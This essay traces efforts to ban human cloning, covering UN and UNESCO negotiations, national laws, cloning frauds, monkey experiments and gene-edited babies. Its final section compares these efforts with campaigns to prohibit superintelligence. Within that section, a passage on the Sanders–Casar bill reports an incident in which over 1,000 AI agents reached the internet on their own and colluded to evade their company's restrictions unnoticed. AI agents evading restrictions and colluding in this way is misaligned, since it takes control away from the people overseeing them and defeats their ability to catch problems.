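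Congress did not face the difficulties peculiar to the UN. Its members worked in one language, and a law would have applied to the whole country even if some states objected. They still divided over research cloning and failed to ban reproductive cloning, which almost all of them condemned. This suggests that the UN's procedures were not the main reason it failed. The number of votes required did matter, however. The House of Representatives, which decides by simple majority, twice passed a comprehensive ban, much as the General Assembly later passed its declaration. The Senate needed wider agreement and could not reach it.

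Other federal rules partly restricted human cloning. Since the mid-1990s Congress has barred the use of federal money to create embryos for research. In 1998 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines, wrote to research institutions that anyone who wanted to clone a person needed its permission, and that it would refuse because of unresolved safety questions. The agency took no further action on the letter, according to The New Atlantis. Because the refusal was based on safety, the agency might have had to reconsider if cloning had become safe.

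Some US states passed their own bans. By the mid-2010s seven states, including Michigan and Virginia, banned all human cloning, and ten, including California and Massachusetts, banned only reproductive cloning. More than half of the states had no law on cloning. Some of the existing laws were unclear. A 1973 Minnesota statute seemed to forbid destructive research on embryos, but scientists there did not think it applied to them.

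### Research cloning and the law in Asia

Several Asian governments wanted to encourage stem cell research and banned only reproductive cloning. Japan's parliament passed a cloning law in late 2000, before France and Germany took the issue to the UN. The law set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for placing a cloned embryo in a womb and left research cloning to government guidelines.

South Korea's Bioethics and Biosafety Act took effect in January 2005 with the same maximum penalty. It allowed scientists to clone embryos for research on rare or incurable diseases. Singapore passed a similar law in 2004, which also banned growing an embryo outside the body for more than 14 days. Both countries passed their laws during the UN talks, without waiting for a treaty.

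China initially banned reproductive cloning through ministry guidelines. Tober calls the prohibition "clear and straightforward", but guidelines are easier to change than a statute and carry no prison sentences. In March 2021, after a Chinese scientist had produced the first gene-edited babies, China made it a crime to implant a cloned human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases.

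The following table shows the position in March 2005, when the General Assembly adopted its declaration.

| Country | Main rule | Reproductive cloning | Research cloning | Maximum prison term for reproductive cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Act of 2001 | Crime | Allowed with a licence | 10 years |
| Germany | Act of 1990 | Crime | Crime, on the majority reading | 5 years |
| Spain | Criminal Code of 1995 | Crime | Probably a crime | 5 years |
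| Japan | Act of 2000 | Crime | Left to guidelines | 10 years |
| South Korea | Act in force from 2005 | Crime | Allowed for some diseases | 10 years |
| Singapore | Act of 2004 | Crime | Allowed with approval | 10 years |
| China | Ministry guidelines | Prohibited | Allowed up to 14 days | None |
| United States | No federal statute | Legal in most states | Legal in most states, without federal money | None |

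The countries that allowed research cloning did not treat reproductive cloning more leniently. The United Kingdom, Singapore and South Korea threatened offenders with twice Germany's prison term. This is some evidence against Spain's prediction that a government that allowed research cloning would find it hard to take the ban on reproductive cloning seriously. However, a long sentence in a statute does not show how well the police could detect the crime.

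### Was a treaty still necessary?

In 2004 UNESCO counted 49 countries that had banned reproductive cloning or were preparing to do so. Tober, citing a UNESCO survey from the same year, found that only about 30 countries had passed a law, fewer than one in six members of the UN. The countries still preparing laws on research cloning or embryos included Egypt, Lebanon, the Philippines and the United States, where bills had been before Congress for seven years.

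More recent tallies usually put the number of countries with a ban at about 70. The figure is rough because some lists include guidelines and others count only statutes. Bans on all human cloning are also easily confused with bans on reproductive cloning alone. The New Atlantis reports that more than 30 countries had banned all forms of human cloning by 2005. That number is probably too high, because Tober's list of about 30 countries with a ban on reproductive cloning includes Belgium and the United Kingdom, which both allowed research cloning.

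Even so, the count understates how much the laws achieved, because the countries without them mostly had no cloning research. By early 2005 reproductive cloning was illegal or at least officially prohibited in nearly every country with a serious research programme, apart from the United States. These laws made a treaty less necessary, because a UN convention would mainly have required governments to pass criminal laws, and many of the governments that mattered most had already done so. They had also acted faster than diplomats could, because each government could write a ban to suit its own view of embryos without having to persuade Costa Rica or the Holy See to accept it.

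A treaty would have added some protection even for these countries. Parliaments can repeal their own laws, but a convention would have obliged countries to keep a ban in place for as long as they remained parties to it. It could also have required them to extradite suspects and to prosecute their citizens for offences abroad. The British Act of 2001 had no provision for prosecuting a British doctor who implanted a cloned embryo in another country.

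### The case for a customary rule

States can also be bound without a treaty, through customary international law, which arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A customary rule binds every state except those that objected persistently while it was forming. Arnold Pronto, the lawyer who thought the Costa Rican text would have passed in 2003, has argued that a customary rule against reproductive cloning is emerging.

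There is considerable evidence for this. No state objected to the principle in the UN talks, and most states that voted against the declaration still condemned reproductive cloning. UNESCO's members had approved Article 11 by acclamation in 1997. That same year, the World Health Organization's assembly called the replication of human beings by cloning "ethically unacceptable and contrary to human integrity and morality". The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits reproductive cloning. The growing number of national laws suggests that many governments were sincere.

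Most of these statements express a moral judgement, but customary law requires a belief that the conduct is illegal. President Obama called reproductive cloning "dangerous, profoundly wrong" in 2009, but the United States still had no federal law against it. The absence of cloned babies does not prove much either. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states create a custom by refraining from something only if they feel a legal duty to refrain. Most countries had no cloned babies because nobody there could clone a person or had tried to.

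Tober found that all six legal systems in the thesis either prohibited reproductive cloning or at least did not expressly permit and subsidise it. Almost any country that had never considered the subject would fit the second description. The finding is evidence that no government supported cloning, but it hardly shows that governments accepted a duty to stop private clinics from attempting it.

A customary rule would also have been difficult to enforce. It would have bound governments, but the people who announced plans to clone a baby were private doctors and a religious sect. A court could not normally send a doctor to prison unless a criminal law already covered the act. At best, other governments could have complained to a country that knowingly sheltered a cloning clinic. Custom might still have strengthened a future treaty or embarrassed a government into passing a criminal law.

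### Moving to a country without a ban

Only about 30 countries had bans in force in 2004, so at least 150 others were potential havens for scientists who wanted to clone humans. One scientist had already threatened to move. Minnesota Daily reported in 1998 that Richard Seed, an American physicist who wanted to open a cloning clinic, would take the project to Tijuana, Mexico, if Congress banned human cloning.

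Moving would have been harder than Seed implied. A clinic needs skilled embryologists, a supply of human eggs and women willing to carry the pregnancies, and most of the countries without a law had few people who could do the work. A government that discovered such a clinic could also pass a law quickly, as the British government had done. But it would have to discover the clinic first, and plenty of countries had fertility doctors and no rules on cloning. The most obvious haven was the United States, which had all the necessary skills and no federal ban, so Seed did not need to go to Tijuana.

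Research cloning offers some evidence of what happens when laws differ. In 2013 scientists in Oregon became the first to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos. Oregon had no law on human cloning, and the laboratory could pay women up to $5,000 for their eggs. California allowed research cloning but did not let scientists pay for eggs beyond direct expenses. It could not stop the work in Oregon, but its publicly funded laboratories could not use the Oregon cells, which made the results less useful.

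Germany tried something similar with embryonic stem cells from abroad. A 2002 law let German scientists import them for important research, but only if the cells came from surplus fertility-clinic embryos and foreign laboratories had derived them before 1 January 2002. The cut-off date was meant to stop anyone from destroying new embryos to supply German laboratories. In 2008 parliament moved it to May 2007, after scientists complained that the older cells were no longer good enough. The new date can discourage foreign suppliers only if they believe that lawmakers will not move it again.

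Neither method would work against reproductive cloning. A government can refuse to fund research on imported cells, but it could not decently turn away a cloned child or punish the child for how it was born. A couple who went abroad for the procedure could expect to bring their baby home. The government could instead deter the doctor, with rules on extradition and offences committed abroad like those in Costa Rica's draft treaty. Countries could have adopted such rules separately, but the rules would have worked much better if most countries had them, and that was the strongest remaining reason for a treaty.

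## What happened without a treaty

Nobody has produced a verified human clone. Since the General Assembly adopted its declaration in 2005, scientists have cloned human embryos and monkeys, and well over 100 countries still have no ban on cloning a person. Yet in *Human reproductive cloning*, Stanford law professor Greely (2020) found no sign that anyone had tried to implant a cloned human embryo in a woman. He was even more surprised that nobody had announced a plan to do so. *30 years since Dolly the sheep was born* (Dushyanthen, July 2026) still described human cloning as off limits for reasons of safety and ethics.

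### Clonaid and the Korean fraud

The best-known claim to have cloned a child came during the UN talks, from Clonaid, which the Raelian sect had set up in 1997 under the biochemist Brigitte Boisselier. According to Greely, the group ran a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, until the Food and Drug Administration stopped it, and then moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002, seven weeks after the Sixth Committee had put off its decision, Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve. By 2004 it claimed to have cloned 14 children.

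Clonaid could easily have proved its claim with DNA samples from a child and the donor, but it refused independent tests, supposedly to protect the families' privacy. The claim was implausible anyway, since nobody had yet cloned even a monkey from an adult cell. Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* calls every claim of human cloning since Dolly unfounded. Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos both said they had started cloned pregnancies, but neither announced a birth. Richard Seed, who had threatened to move to Tijuana, seems to have done nothing.

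France and Germany had therefore been rushing to stop people who were nowhere near cloning a child. They could not have known this in 2002, and it was reasonable to take the threat seriously. But the UN's delays probably did not lead to the birth of any cloned children.

There was also a false claim about research cloning, and it fooled the experts. In March 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported in *Science* that his team had cloned human embryos and derived stem cells from them. The next year the team reported 11 more stem cell lines from only 185 eggs. The first paper appeared seven months before the UN debate of October 2004 and made research cloning look much closer to medical use than it was.

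A former member of the team tipped off a South Korean television programme in 2005, and other scientists found duplicated photographs in the second paper. In January 2006 a panel at Seoul National University concluded that the team had no stem cells from cloned embryos. The team had used more than 2,000 human eggs, some from junior researchers in Hwang's laboratory. This happened at a leading university in a rich country, whereas Tanzania and Costa Rica had warned at the UN that scientists would exploit women in poor countries for their eggs.

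### Stem cells without eggs or embryos

In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka of Kyoto University showed that adding a few genes could turn ordinary mouse body cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells. The following year Yamanaka and an American scientist, James Thomson, separately did the same with human cells. Scientists call the results induced pluripotent stem cells, because they have been made ("induced") to be able to become any type of cell in the body ("pluripotent"). When made from a patient's cells, they carry that patient's DNA, which had been the main attraction of research cloning. Making them is far simpler than cloning and requires no eggs or embryos.

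This removed much of the practical reason for the dispute at the UN. Spain was partly right when it argued in 2002 that scientists could find safer treatments by working with adult cells, although it meant the stem cells that adults already have. Scientists still needed embryonic stem cells for comparison, but they could get them from surplus fertility-clinic embryos without cloning.

With hindsight, the best proposal of 2002 was to ban reproductive cloning permanently and research cloning for at most five years. If states had adopted it in 2003, the ban on research cloning would have expired around 2008, just after the discovery of the new cells. Patients would have lost very little, because nobody derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo before 2013. Nobody could have predicted this in 2002, however, and without the discovery, a five-year pause might well have ended with both camps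 repeating the same arguments.

Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon derived the first stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, after practising on more than 15,000 monkey eggs. Adding caffeine to the culture medium helped make the method work in humans. Other laboratories soon repeated the result, and by 2014 scientists had also cloned embryos from the cells of adults. Few people now needed these embryos for their stem cells, but the work showed that a cloned human embryo could develop for five or six days, long enough for a doctor to implant it.

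Spain predicted in 2002 that lawful research cloning would lead to clandestine reproductive cloning. There is no sign that it has, but this is not a strong test of the prediction. Most scientists moved from research cloning to induced pluripotent stem cells, so fewer laboratories make cloned embryos than either camp expected.

### The risks, judged from monkeys

Monkey cloning is the best available guide to what would happen if someone tried to clone a person. Mitalipov's cloned monkey embryos yielded stem cells in 2007 but never a live monkey. A team in Shanghai produced live monkeys a decade later by treating each embryo with two substances that help the egg reset the donor cell's genes. *Cloning of Macaque Monkeys by Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* (2018) reported two healthy babies from 21 surrogate mothers, and BioWorld put the number of transferred embryos at 79.

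The Shanghai researchers then cloned a monkey whose genes they had edited, as they described in *Cloning of a gene-edited macaque monkey by somatic cell nuclear transfer* (2019). Both experiments used long-tailed macaques. The closely related rhesus monkey proved harder to clone. Liao, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* (2024) that the usual method produced one live birth from 484 embryos, and that the infant died within a day.

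| Experiment | Embryos transferred | Surrogates | Surrogates pregnant | Live births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tailed macaques, cells from a fetus (2018) | 79 | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| Long-tailed macaques, cells from a gene-edited monkey (2019) | 325 | 65 | 16 | 5 |
| Rhesus monkeys, usual method (2024) | 484 | 96 | 22 | 1 |
| Rhesus monkeys, with a replaced outer layer (2024) | 11 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The last row refers to work by Liao and colleagues, who found that cloned monkeys often had thick placentas, some with heavy calcium deposits, and that cloned embryos had lost some of the chemical marks that keep one parent's copy of certain genes switched off. To get round the placental problem, the team replaced the inner cell mass of a fertilised embryo with that of a cloned one. The fertilised embryo's outer layer then formed most of the placenta. One healthy male was born and was still alive more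 than two years later.

The team started with 113 cloned embryos and lost most of them before transfer, so the rate of one birth from 11 transferred embryos overstates the improvement. The other pregnancy, with twins, miscarried. A single survivor is too little evidence that the method is safer. Using it in humans would also mean destroying a fertilised embryo for each attempt, which would give opponents of embryo research a second reason to object.

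The two healthy monkeys of 2018 and the rhesus survivor were all cloned from fetal cells. Most people who might want a clone would presumably want a clone of somebody already born. The Shanghai team also tried cloning from adult monkeys' cells in 2018 and got 22 pregnancies in 42 surrogates. Only two babies were born, and both soon died.

The 2019 experiment, which used cells from a monkey already born, went better. If a fertility clinic could match its results, each live birth would take on average 65 embryos and 13 women. The clinic would need at least 65 eggs, or five or six rounds of hormone treatment and egg collection if each round produced a dozen. At least 11 of the 16 pregnancies in that experiment failed. In rhesus monkeys, most losses of cloned fetuses came around day 40 of pregnancy, while losses after ordinary fertilisation in the laboratory peaked around day 140. Early miscarriages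 are usually less dangerous for the mother, but a clinic would still have to persuade many women to risk them.

Cloning humans might be easier than cloning monkeys, since fertility clinics know human embryos much better than anyone knows monkey embryos, but it might also be harder. The only way to find out would be to try it on women and children, which no respectable ethics committee would approve.

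### UNESCO tries again, 2008 to 2011

The question of a treaty came up again while these experiments were still under way. In a November 2007 report, the United Nations University, a research body, gave governments a choice between banning reproductive cloning and preparing laws to protect clones from discrimination and abuse, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UN report calls for worldwide ban on human cloning*. The university considered a narrow ban the most politically viable option, according to Live Science's *Ban Cloning or Prepare for Consequences*. UNESCO's director-general asked the organisation's International Bioethics Committee to examine the report, and a UNESCO paper shows that the committee's officers put cloning on its programme in January 2008.

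UNESCO has two bioethics committees with 36 members each. The International Bioethics Committee consists of independent experts, while the Intergovernmental Bioethics Committee represents states. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) traces how both committees handled human cloning, using official records and notes from meetings in 2010 and 2011.

A working group of the experts changed its mind twice. In September 2008 it recommended a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. Many participants at the October meetings doubted that governments' positions had changed enough since 2005 to avoid another quarrel, and in June 2009 the group decided a treaty would be premature. By October 2010 it wanted a treaty or a moratorium, and the experts' committee called a binding ban "imperative".

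States showed little enthusiasm for a treaty at the joint meeting that month. The American delegation asked why one was "back on the table", and Germany and Brazil also preferred to leave things as they were. One expert asked the two countries why a treaty was premature in 2010 if they had thought it timely in 2001. Some developing countries did want a treaty, though not necessarily one that banned cloning.

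In 2011 the working group drafted a final statement that would have banned reproductive cloning, or at least placed a moratorium on it, and left research cloning to national law. This was essentially the French and German plan of 2001. The experts' committee declined to adopt it. Some members had come to doubt one of the moral objections, that a clone would suffer from other people's belief that genes determine a person's life. Others saw no point in pressing governments that could not agree. That September the states' committee asked UNESCO only to keep following developments.

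The committee's outgoing chair thought consensus would never be possible because the dispute was really about the status of the early embryo. That dispute explains the UN's failure in 2005 better than UNESCO's, because the UNESCO draft let each country decide whether to allow research cloning. Germany and the United States had led opposing camps in 2002, but both argued against a new treaty in 2010. Their governments may not have wanted to spend more years on a practice that nobody seemed close to carrying out.

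Langlois puts more blame on the way UNESCO worked. The chair had refused a vote because the experts always decided by consensus, which in effect gave each of the 36 members a veto. The public session on cloning in 2011 lasted little more than an hour. Langlois recommends workshops, exchanges of model laws and voluntary pledges like those in the Paris climate agreement. These would probably have helped developing countries write their own laws, which many of them wanted. They would have done less for the treaty, because the experts could only make recommendations and states would still have had to want a treaty.

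When UNESCO cannot get a treaty on bioethics, it normally settles for a declaration, but the UN had already adopted a declaration on cloning in 2005. This made matters worse, because the working group could recommend only a treaty, which most states did not want, or more discussion.

In 2015 the experts again called for a binding ban on reproductive cloning, and this time the states' committee found their advice "pertinent and timely". Langlois suggests that the cloning of human embryos in 2013 may have made the danger seem more real, or that longer meetings had helped. But UNESCO did not begin drafting a treaty, and its expert committee's programme for 2016 and 2017 did not mention cloning.

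### Why nobody has cloned a child

Four explanations are plausible: the technical danger, the law, a taboo among scientists and a lack of demand.

The danger and difficulty of human cloning are almost enough to explain why nobody cloned a child in the early years. Until 2013, nobody could keep a cloned human embryo alive long enough to implant it, so the absence of cloned children between 2005 and 2013 is no evidence that laws or moral objections worked. After cloned monkeys were born in 2018, a skilled team might have succeeded with a human, but only after a series of failed pregnancies.

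Laws against cloning probably mattered less than their supporters hoped. Greely points out that these laws have changed little since the early 2000s and that many countries never passed one. Clonaid found a haven in the Bahamas, much as UN delegates had feared, but it lacked the skill to clone a human. National bans may have had more effect on scientists who had that skill, because most of them worked in countries with a ban or an active regulator and could have lost their licences, grants and careers.

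The conduct of Mitalipov's team is some evidence of a taboo. The team cloned human embryos in a state with no law against implanting them, but did not try to implant them. This was not purely a matter of conscience, because the Food and Drug Administration would have objected. *The researchers who achieved Chile's first cloned horse* (Castro, October 2026) quotes the scientists as saying that cloning humans "would not be complicated" and that the only limitation was ethical. However, the results in monkeys suggest that cloning a human would be very complicated.

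The taboo against human cloning is also hard to separate from the danger of the procedure. Danger was the only objection on which the American bioethics commission of 1997 could agree. If cloning became as safe as ordinary fertility treatment, some scientists would probably drop their opposition.

Demand is the hardest of the four to measure. Most couples who want a genetically related child can have one through ordinary fertility treatment, but Greely sees other potential customers, including parents who have lost a child and billionaires who might want to clone themselves. Companies already clone dogs, livestock and polo ponies, and they survive on a fairly small market. However, someone who pays to clone a dog can tolerate several failures more easily than a couple hoping for a baby.

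Some people who might once have wanted a clone for medical reasons can now use other methods. In July 2026 Bryan Johnson, a wealthy American who campaigns for longer life, announced that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"* (Landymore, 2026) explained that the "clone" consisted only of induced pluripotent stem cells made from his own body.

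Demand may be emerging for human clones as a source of spare organs. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that John Schloendorn, founder of the Californian company R3 Bio, had proposed "brainless clones" for this purpose. The company publicly describes its work as growing nonsentient monkey "organ sacks" to replace animal testing. It called any allegation that it intended to create human clones false, according to Silicon Canals' *Silicon Valley startup backed by Tim Draper pitches growing brainless human clones*. Many national bans prohibit placing a cloned embryo in a womb. They would cover a brainless clone carried by a surrogate, but might not cover one grown in an artificial womb, if that becomes possible.

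### The gene-edited babies of 2018

In November 2018 the public learned that He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, had edited the genes of human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. A third child followed some months later. The fathers had HIV, and he had tried to disable a gene that the virus uses to enter cells. Doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so there was little medical need for the editing.

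This case helps to separate the four explanations, because Chinese ministry guidelines prohibited both cloned and gene-edited babies, and most scientists opposed both, but neither stopped He Jiankui from editing embryos. The main difference was that editing was much easier than cloning. It began with normally fertilised embryos, which can lead to pregnancy at ordinary rates, so a handful of couples was enough. The couples also had a reason to take part, since they wanted children without HIV. An ambitious scientist could expect more glory from preventing disease than from copying a person. Similarly, Greely thinks that editing may have drawn attention away from cloning because it promised an improved child rather than a copy.

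The comparison suggests that danger and weak demand have protected the ban on cloning at least as much as law and taboo have. But it is only one case, and the taboo on embryo editing was somewhat weaker than the one on cloning. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that trials of embryo editing might one day be acceptable under strict conditions. He Jiankui could therefore claim that he had only acted early, while someone who cloned a child would have found much less support from any official body.

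A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. After his release he told NPR, the American public radio network, that the twins were healthy but declined to give details, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Gene editing embryos* (2025). Greely suggests that the sentence may have discouraged some ambitious young scientists, or at least made them more careful about where they work.

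An American journalist, Antonio Regalado, exposed the experiment, which no inspector had discovered. Regalado found documents that the team had posted in a Chinese registry of clinical trials, and published the story on 25 November 2018. The Associated Press, which already knew about the births, published its own story within hours, and He Jiankui released videos announcing them. The twins were already several weeks old. Several scientists in the United States had known about his plans or the pregnancy, but none had made them public.

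The case therefore came to light largely because He Jiankui wanted recognition. A doctor who cloned a child for a rich client would have no reason to register a trial or talk to reporters. The child would look like any other baby, and nobody would compare its DNA with the donor's unless they already suspected something, so someone may have cloned a child in secret.

Secretly cloning a human is very unlikely to succeed. If human cloning works about as badly as monkey cloning, a secret project would need dozens of women and a skilled staff, and most of the pregnancies would fail. Any of these people could talk, as a member of Hwang's team did. Secrecy would become much easier if the technique improved enough for one doctor to succeed with one or two patients. An inspection system designed around today's failure rates might then miss such a project.

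### Companies that want to edit embryos

While cloning has stayed on the fringe, embryo editing has attracted investors. In August 2025 Cathy Tie, a biotech entrepreneur, announced a company called Manhattan Project to prevent genetic disease. NPR (2025) described it as the first company to say publicly that it planned to create gene-edited babies. American rules prohibit this, mainly through a clause in federal budget laws that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications.

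Tie launched a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. The company said in a statement that it would work only in the United States and under independent ethical review. Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws, which give some patients access to unapproved treatments, as a possible way around the federal limits. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* called this an "end-run". In September, Stein (2026) reported in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company hoped to prove that its technology's benefits outweighed the risks.

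The science is moving in the same direction. In a paper posted in May 2026, researchers including Dieter Egli of Columbia University used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, to correct harmful gene variants in human embryos. The researchers called clinical use "premature" in the paper, as the Center for Genetics and Society noted. One remaining problem is that some embryos end up with the edit in only some of their cells. Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos for fertility patients, will pay for the next stage of the work because the federal government does not fund such research, according to The New York Times (2026).

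Unlike He Jiankui, who broke the rules in secret, these companies are openly trying to show that the rules should change. They can appeal to parents who carry serious genetic diseases, although many of them could already avoid passing on the disease by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one. Cloning has no comparable group of patients behind it, so the ban on it has faced much less pressure.

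## The campaign to prohibit superintelligence and its appeal to the cloning precedent

Nobody has cloned a child, and some campaigners take this as proof that societies can turn down a powerful technology. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, cites it to argue that governments can stop companies from building superintelligence. On 22 October 2025, the institute launched its campaign for a prohibition, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

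### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". It does not specify how large a majority either condition requires, or who would decide whether each had been met.

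The wording leaves room for people who never want superintelligence. The prohibition is "not lifted before" both conditions hold, so they are necessary for lifting it but may not be sufficient. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), shows how differently the signers understood it. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio wanted to learn how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far". Stuart Russell, also an AI scientist, said the proposal was not a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But most people use "moratorium" to mean a halt that lasts until certain conditions hold.

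The signers include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, Prince Harry and the musician will.i.am. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. The chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu AI also signed, according to *Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The statement has more than 71,000 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

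A list of signatories that includes both Bannon and Rice is politically useful, but the alliance may not last. The fifty governments that sponsored the UN's cloning resolution in 2001 split over research cloning within three months.

The institute also published a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5 per cent supported unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95 per cent presumably includes people who were undecided or wanted only some rules. The view held by 64 per cent, still a clear majority, is closer to the campaign's demand.

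In an open letter in March 2023, the institute had instead called on laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for six months. Fortune (2023) reported that 1,100 prominent technologists and researchers signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. None of the leading companies paused training.

Unlike the letter, which had an end date and would have interrupted work that companies were already doing, the 2025 statement has no end date and concerns a system that nobody had built. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that any reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for the next few years. That limited effect probably made the statement easier to sign, but his estimate of how long it would last may have been too long. On 3 September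 2026 OpenAI released a model called Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most mental work as well as a person.

### A treaty proposal and a bill in Congress

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, proposed a diplomatic plan for the ban in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in the magazine Persuasion. Under the plan, the United States would prohibit superintelligence at home and then negotiate an agreement with other countries. The members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against any outsider that tried to build it. Miotti thinks governments could monitor compliance because a handful of companies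 make the most advanced chips and large data centres show up in satellite images. But monitoring may become impossible within a few years, as chips and algorithms improve.

Miotti's model is nuclear arms control, which fits badly in one respect. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the treaty against their spread has worked by keeping that number small, but a ban on superintelligence would have to keep the number at zero. Human cloning is one of the few technologies whose use has stayed at zero, which helps explain why Tegmark likes it as a precedent.

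Miotti also argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. Even if that is true, it does not guarantee a treaty. No government wanted cloned babies, but the UN talks still failed because some governments valued research that used the same technique.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, is the best-known scientist on the other side. He has long considered such proposals far too early, and in 2024 he compared them to demanding rules for jet airliners in 1925. The comparison works only if superintelligence is still decades away. Brockman's remark about Astra may be salesmanship, but it still weakens the comparison, because few people were selling jet travel in 1925.

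In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives several recent incidents as reasons. In one, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to evade the company's restrictions, and OpenAI didn't notice for nearly two weeks.

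The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules, according to the official summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Companies that broke the ban would face a "corporate death penalty", presumably forced dissolution. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the British maximum for implanting a cloned embryo. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

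### Tegmark's argument from cloning

Shortly after the statement's launch, Tegmark argued that people can stop a very profitable technology because they have already done so with human cloning. He made the argument in an interview published as The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence*. It challenges the common assumption that someone will always build a technology that brings enough profit and power. Tegmark asked the interviewer to imagine the money in making a million clones of one person, with improved DNA. Yet scientists and the public, he said, found the idea disgusting and feared losing control over the human species. Cloning became "super stigmatized", governments banned it, and there are no human clones.

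Legal scholars use the example too. *From Slaves to Synths* (Chesterman, 2026) lists human cloning alongside biological and chemical weapons as "positive examples" of red lines.

The argument needs only one counterexample to answer someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable. But cloning counts as one only if it was possible and profitable, and people chose to stop it.

The profit from human cloning is doubtful. Clones would be born as babies and need about 18 years of care, and their maker could not own them or sell their work. The realistic income was fees from a small number of private clients. An AI company, by contrast, owns its model, can copy it in minutes and can rent it to millions of customers at once. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres because they expect large returns from AI.

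People also had little chance of cloning a human for most of the period in which they supposedly held back. Tegmark dates the debate to the 1970s, when scientists did discuss human cloning, but Dolly the sheep was not born until 1996, and scientists did not report healthy monkeys cloned from body cells until 2018. AI developers, by contrast, have had a working product at every step, and each improvement has brought in customers who help to pay for the next.

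Tegmark is right that cloning stopped without a worldwide treaty. National laws left large gaps, including the United States, but these mattered little because hardly anyone with the necessary skill wanted to use them. Gaps in a ban on superintelligence would be more serious. A cloned child born in a country without a law would have been a scandal and perhaps a tragedy for one family, while a superintelligence built in one country could threaten people everywhere, if the campaigners are right about the danger. But most of the companies that could build one soon are in the United States and China, so two national laws would cover much more of the field than two national cloning bans did.

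The taboo among scientists against cloning babies is a stronger part of the precedent. It was probably one reason Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team never tried to implant its cloned human embryos, although Oregon had no law against doing so. Tegmark wants AI researchers to develop a similar taboo about superintelligence. That is harder because several companies now advertise superintelligence as their goal, whereas no respectable laboratory ever said it was trying to clone a baby.

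### Barnett's objection and the falling cost of computing

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, made the standard objection to the cloning comparison in 2023. Several well-funded companies were trying hard to build AGI, and Barnett doubted that this had ever been true of human cloning. The payoff from AGI would probably be much larger and come sooner. Barnett also thought a taboo would be harder to create, because few people are disgusted by chatbots and the chips used for AI also run video games.

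Barnett guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while training an AGI might eventually cost about $1 million. The owner could then copy the AGI onto other machines, so perhaps a single success by one rich person would be enough. Making one human clone doesn't make the next any easier, because each requires new eggs, another surrogate mother and more failed pregnancies.

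Falling costs would also limit how long a ban could stay effective. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. Suppose an international ban on new chips made computing eleven times as expensive. About three and a half halvings, or seven to ten years, would cancel that increase. Better algorithms would shorten the time. One estimate for computer vision is that the computing needed for a given result halves about every nine months. If both trends continued, the ban's effect on cost would disappear in about two years.

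Barnett concluded that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state. Campaigners replied that governments would at first need to control only very large collections of chips, not people's gaming computers. They expected disgust to grow once robots started taking jobs. They had no good answer to Barnett's doubt that the whole world would ever agree AI was so dangerous, and feared that it might take a disaster to persuade people.

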